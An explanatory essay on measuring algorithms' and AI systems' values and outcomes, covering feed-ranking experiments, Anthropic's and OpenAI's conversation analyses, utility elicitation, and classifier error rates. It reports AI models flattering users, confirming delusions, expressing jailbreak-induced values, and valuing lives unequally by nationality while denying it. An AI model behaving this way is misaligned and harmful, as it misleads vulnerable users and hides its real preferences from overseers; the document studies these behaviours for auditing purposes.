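*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's help. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 finished. Some also installed software that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

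After adjusting for differences between users, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed, an increase of about 20%. Liberal posts were 1.0 point more common, an increase of 3%. Posts from news organisations fell by 58%, while posts from political activists rose by 27%.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties didn't change. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political attitudes, although about three times as many people were in that part of the experiment.

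A likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If the change in follows is the reason, the chronological feed already contains some of the algorithm's past influence, so comparing the two feeds will understate the algorithm's total effect.

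#### Why the effect isn't a political preference

These experiments show that the algorithm changed which political posts people saw, but not that it gave any weight to politics. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. If conservative posts attracted more engagement in 2023, an algorithm that ignored politics would still have promoted them.

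It is also possible that somebody at X built in a preference. Elon Musk's views can't explain Twitter's tilt in 2020, because he hadn't bought the company yet, but the later tilt might have a different cause. An auditor with access to the algorithm could compare conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, predicted engagement wouldn't be the whole explanation.

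Outsiders can test some narrower suspicions. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' ranked and chronological feeds from before Twitter became X. Accounts that paid for verification through Twitter Blue were no more visible than unverified ones, which counts against the idea that the algorithm favoured paying customers at the time.

### Whose values the outcomes reflect

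A fleet's outcomes often depend on people as well as software. In one of the January school-bus cases, the Waymo car stopped and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that the worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. The outcome record counts this as an illegal pass by a Waymo, even though the car's software had stopped for the bus.

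An auditor could replay this encounter with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car waits, the pass depended on both the worker's mistake and Waymo's decision to let one person's answer override what the car had detected. Outcomes in other systems also depend partly on people's choices, such as the settings that Workday's customers choose. Auditors can study the effect of those settings by comparing customers who use the same software with different settings.

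Dividing the responsibility into shares may still be impossible. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of posts in a feed that are angry.

| | Users who click more on angry posts | Users who click equally on all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by predicted clicks | 30% | 15% |
| Newest first | 15% | 15% |

The ranking and the users' habits together add 15 percentage points, and the table shows that changing either one would remove the whole increase. The company could say that the feed merely reflects its users, and the users could say they never saw so much anger until the company started ranking posts. Both statements are true, so more data wouldn't settle the dispute. But the company can change the ranking for everyone at once, while the users would have to change their habits one by one.

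## Values counted in chatbot conversations

A chatbot's decisions are mostly written answers, so its developer has a direct record of them and doesn't need to infer them from crashes. The record also includes the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so the developer knows the exposure, which most AI incident reports leave out. But nobody can read millions of conversations, and many users would object if the company's staff tried, so developers have language models do the reading.

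### How a model reads the conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studies conversations in bulk with a tool called Clio. A typical study has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. A model discards the conversations that have nothing to do with the research question.
3. A model reads each remaining conversation and answers set questions about it with short labels, leaving out private details.
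4. Software groups labels with similar meanings, and a model writes a name and description for each group.
5. The tool removes any label that came from only one or a few conversations and gives the researchers the totals.

Removing the rare labels protects users, but it also hides the rarest behaviour. A kind of harm that happened in only one conversation wouldn't appear in the results, however serious it was.

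### The values Claude expressed

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used this method to find out which values Claude expresses to users. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, leave little room for values, so they kept only conversations that called for judgement, such as those about whether to change careers. That left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

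The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide an answer. For example, if a user complains that a job isn't what they expected, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, and the labelling model might record "personal agency". It found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers, with an average of four mentions per conversation.

The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five account for nearly a quarter of all mentions. A few rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were the opposite of what Anthropic had tried to train into Claude. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, suggests that these probably came from jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

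Many of the less common values depended on the task. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology. Huang and colleagues measured this by comparing how often a value appeared in a task with how often it would appear if the two were unrelated. For example, if relationship advice made up 5% of all value mentions and "healthy boundaries" appeared 1,000 times, about 50 of those mentions would be expected in relationship advice. If 200 appeared there, the excess would be about 22 standard deviations. The study's threshold for significance was 4.33, and "historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for controversial events.

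As with the standard-deviation test for hiring, a high score is strong evidence that a link exists but doesn't mean the link is large.

The labelling model also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
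| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

Excluding the last row, Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time and resisted them 8% of the time. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. In 20.1% of supportive conversations, Claude repeated a value the user had expressed, compared with 1.2% of conversations with strong resistance. According to Anthropic's summary, some of this mirroring may be appropriate and some may be sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), but the data can't separate the two.

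### How reliable are the labels?

Six people checked the labels on samples of conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research. The filter had correctly classified 97.8% of 90 conversations as factual or subjective. In a separate set of 80, the reviewers accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases, for users' values in 93.8% and for Claude's type of response in 90.0%.

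These figures are less reassuring than they look. The reviewers judged whether the model's list of values covered what they would have said themselves, which is an easier test to pass than matching a list someone else drew up independently. Huang and colleagues didn't test how often two reviewers agreed. The 10% error rate for response types is also larger than the share of conversations with any resistance. Most of the errors may be harmless confusions between mild and strong support, which the reviewers found hard to tell apart, but a sample of 80 would typically contain only two or three cases of strong resistance, too few to check that label.

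The instructions to the labelling model also affect how often it finds user values. It found them in 45.1% of conversations when it listed only values that users had stated explicitly, and in 64.3% when it classified Claude's response and could also consider values that users strongly implied.

Using Claude to label its own responses may create a bias that the human checks would miss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model might tend to find helpfulness because Anthropic trained it to be helpful. Similarly, if Claude tends to flatter people and labels flattery as encouragement, the results will overstate how much it encourages them. Labelling the same conversations with another company's model would reveal some of these biases, though models trained on similar text may share others.

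### Expressed values aren't weights

Even with perfect labels, the counts would include only the values that Claude expressed. If Claude writes a prayer for someone, the labelling model may record "religious devotion", even though Claude only did what the user asked. Frequency is also a poor guide to priority. Claude can be clear in almost every answer without sacrificing much, and it rarely has to choose between clarity and a user's safety. Claude could therefore favour a value that appears in 0.1% of conversations over one that appears in 16.6% every time the two conflict.

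Refusals are more informative because they involve a tradeoff. Suppose Claude answers a chemistry question that one asker in 1,000 would misuse, but refuses a similar question that one in 100 would misuse. If a refusal does the same harm to each honest user in both cases, Claude treats one misuse as between 99 and 999 times as bad as leaving one honest user without an answer. Calculating this weight for real refusals would require knowing how many people would have misused the answer, which the conversations don't show.

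Users also choose the topics and the model. If "healthy boundaries" became twice as common next year, the reason might be that more people were asking for relationship advice. In another of the study's samples, 62.1% of conversations with Claude 3 Opus were subjective, compared with 43.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a raw comparison of the two models' values would partly measure what people use them for.

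Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, deals with this better. It covers 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally across three newer models and 20 languages, and adjusts for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The Decoder reports that the conversations come from two weeks in May. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and looked for groups of values that tended to appear together. They found four main scales, such as warmth versus rigour, which together explain 15% of the variation between conversations.

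Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models and Sonnet 4.6 the most deferential to users, but the gap between their averages was only 0.38 standard deviations. If conversations are normally distributed on this scale, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that if a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each asked Claude to assess an identical business plan, they might come away with different impressions of it.

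The adjustment for users' values could hide part of a real difference between models. For example, if a cautious model makes its users more cautious during a conversation, the adjustment would count some of the model's influence as the users' own values. The languages are also harder to compare than the models, because the labelling model might label ordinary politeness in Arabic as warmth.

### Exchange rates between lives

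Asking a model to choose between two outcomes is a more direct way to measure a trade-off. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

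They then gave every outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model seemed to prefer it. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap of one combined standard deviation gives 84%. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the GPT-4o choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sets of three.

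To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as about ten American lives (e^2.3). This is roughly the exchange rate measured for GPT-4o. The same model may deny preferring one nationality if asked directly.

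The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small changes in the answers. If a is 0.5, moving one country's b by 0.45 changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 2.5. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences stayed the same across these tasks, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

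Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured stayed stable when they translated or rephrased the questions or added unrelated text. The two results are compatible, because a model's preferences can be consistent within each setting but differ between settings. Differences between settings matter for a fleet because people almost always have a task in mind when they use a chatbot.

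GPT-4o wasn't among the five models, so the newer study doesn't directly retest the ten-to-one rate. A change by a factor of 2.47 would move that rate to about four-to-one or 25-to-one, both still far from equality, but the same change could erase or reverse a two-to-one preference. In other tests, rewording the question weakened GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities, and letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to one-to-one.

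The exchange rates also depend on what a model already believes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. The low utility would then reflect a mistaken belief, even if the model gave great weight to curing cancer.

### Why the measures disagree

When a model chooses between descriptions, the choice has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore classifies the choices in *Utility Engineering* as stated preferences, and uses choices between real tasks instead. It also cites an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that the utilities carry over to other answers, though only in imaginary situations. When they asked open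 questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The measures could diverge for a hypothetical chatbot that gives medical advice in English and Hindi. A labelling model finds "patient wellbeing" equally often in both languages. When the chatbot has to choose between saving an English speaker and a Hindi speaker, it slightly prefers the Hindi speaker. But its training data contained less medical text in Hindi, so its Hindi answers more often fail to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, and more Hindi speakers die.

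All of these measurements could be accurate. The deaths are the most relevant evidence of the chatbot's effective values, and they suggest that it gives less weight to Hindi speakers. But the cause is low ability, which a forced choice between lives couldn't have revealed. Outcomes are also imperfect evidence, because some people will ignore good advice and others will get help despite bad advice.

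### Signs of crisis and dependence

Developers also use bulk analysis to estimate how often conversations involve serious risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for ChatGPT:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
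| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week, and 0.15% about 1.2 million. These figures reflect the condition of ChatGPT's users more than ChatGPT's behavior. Many of these people would have been in crisis even if they had never used ChatGPT, and the rates alone don't show whether its answers helped or harmed them.

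OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the share of responses that fell short of its guidelines in these areas by 65% to 80%. It didn't publish the share in ordinary use before or after the update, so readers can't tell how many such responses remained. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, but they agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

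*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed people's delusions of persecution, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

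Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute mental-health crisis. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate could therefore rise if more people asked Claude for relationship advice, even if its answers stayed the same.

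Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate of disempowerment potential rose over that period, including within the high-risk topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the rise. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but more vulnerable people may also have started to give ratings. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trained its model to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage disempowering behaviour.

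### Most flagged conversations can be false alarms

Rates this low are hard to measure with an imperfect classifier. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other conversations it doesn't flag. In this example, one conversation in 1,000 is a real case, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
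| Real cases | 1,000 | 900 |
| Other conversations | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, about 8%, are real cases. A developer that reported the flagged share as the rate of harm would overstate that rate about elevenfold. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, comparing them to tests for rare diseases.

A developer that knows the error rates can correct the total:

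true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.1%. But it requires a very accurate figure for specificity. If a developer used 98.95% instead of 99%, the estimate would fall to 0.04%. At 98.9%, it would be negative. The developer would need about 150,000 hand-checked harmless conversations to measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points.

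Checking a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. Among 1,000 of them, reviewers would find about 83 real cases, enough to estimate the total number of correctly flagged conversations to within about 20%. The developer would still need to know the sensitivity to account for missed cases, and the reviewers would have to read private conversations about very distressing experiences.

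Another option is to run a second classifier on whatever the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 810 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a short story about a delusional character could fool both classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues used one model to screen conversations and a stronger one to rate their severity. The screening kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The second figure isn't very reassuring when the reported rate of severe cases is 0.076%, because a "moderate" case that the model rated "severe" still counts as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for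 about two thirds of the reported rate.

One known error is that the classifier was meant to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but the second-largest category it flagged was people who wanted Claude to be their servant. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise estimates.

### When the classifier treats groups differently

Errors can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 0.1% of its conversations in both English and Hindi. The classifier catches 90% of these cases in each language, but its specificity is 99% in English and 98.5% in Hindi, perhaps because it sometimes misclassifies Hindi idioms.

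| Per million conversations | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 14,985 |
| Total flagged | 10,890 | 15,885 |

The chatbot appears to give harmful advice 46% more often in Hindi. With a million conversations in each language, the gap would be about 31 standard errors, so it would pass any significance test.

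The same errors can hide a real difference. If specificity were 99% in both languages but the chatbot gave harmful advice twice as often in Hindi, the classifier would flag 11,780 Hindi conversations per million, only 8% more than in English.

An auditor should therefore check flagged conversations separately for each group. In the table, reviewers would find that about 8.3% of the English flags and 5.7% of the Hindi ones were correct. Multiplying each share by the number of flags in that language gives 900 correct flags in both, so the apparent difference disappears. This still assumes that the classifier is equally sensitive in both languages, which the auditor could test by having people write harmful conversations in each and measuring how many the classifier catches.

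### Counting what agents do

An AI agent can run code, send emails or place orders, so its logs contain actions as well as text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and found that 73% appeared to have some human involvement.

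The 0.8% figure depends on counting tool calls rather than jobs. If an agent edits 499 files and then emails a customer on each job, only 0.2% of its tool calls are irreversible, but every job ends with an action it can't undo. Anthropic notes that long jobs, especially in software, make up more of its sample than they would if it had counted deployments. It couldn't reliably group a customer's separate calls into complete jobs.

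Anthropic also couldn't always tell whether an action was real. Some of the riskiest-looking groups involved stealing data, but Anthropic believes many of these were tests. It also couldn't confirm whether financial trades Claude had ordered went through. An auditor trying to infer an agent's weights would need to know, for each irreversible action, what else the agent could have done and whether the customer had told it to act.

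### What happened to the user

Even a complete conversation log usually omits what happened afterward. If a chatbot advises someone to leave a partner, the log won't show whether they left or whether they were better off. Sharma and colleagues looked for later messages in the same conversation that revealed what users had done. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. For example, some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

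These rates are probably too low, because most people don't return to the same conversation to report what happened. The people who do may also be unusual. Someone who regrets sending a message may come back to complain, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy has no regret to report, and most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs continued to believe them.

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person across conversations. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over time, through small signs spread across many messages. Linking a user's conversations would help detect such risks, but it would somewhat reduce the user's privacy and still miss what happened offline.

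Anthropic's July 2026 study didn't measure effects on users either. It proposes interviewing them about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, and comparing the answers with the values Claude expressed. But people in distress may both get warmer answers and report lower wellbeing, which would confound the comparison. A developer could avoid this by randomly assigning willing users to one of two versions of a model, as in the experiments on social media feeds, and asking them a few months later whether they had lost friends or made decisions they regretted.
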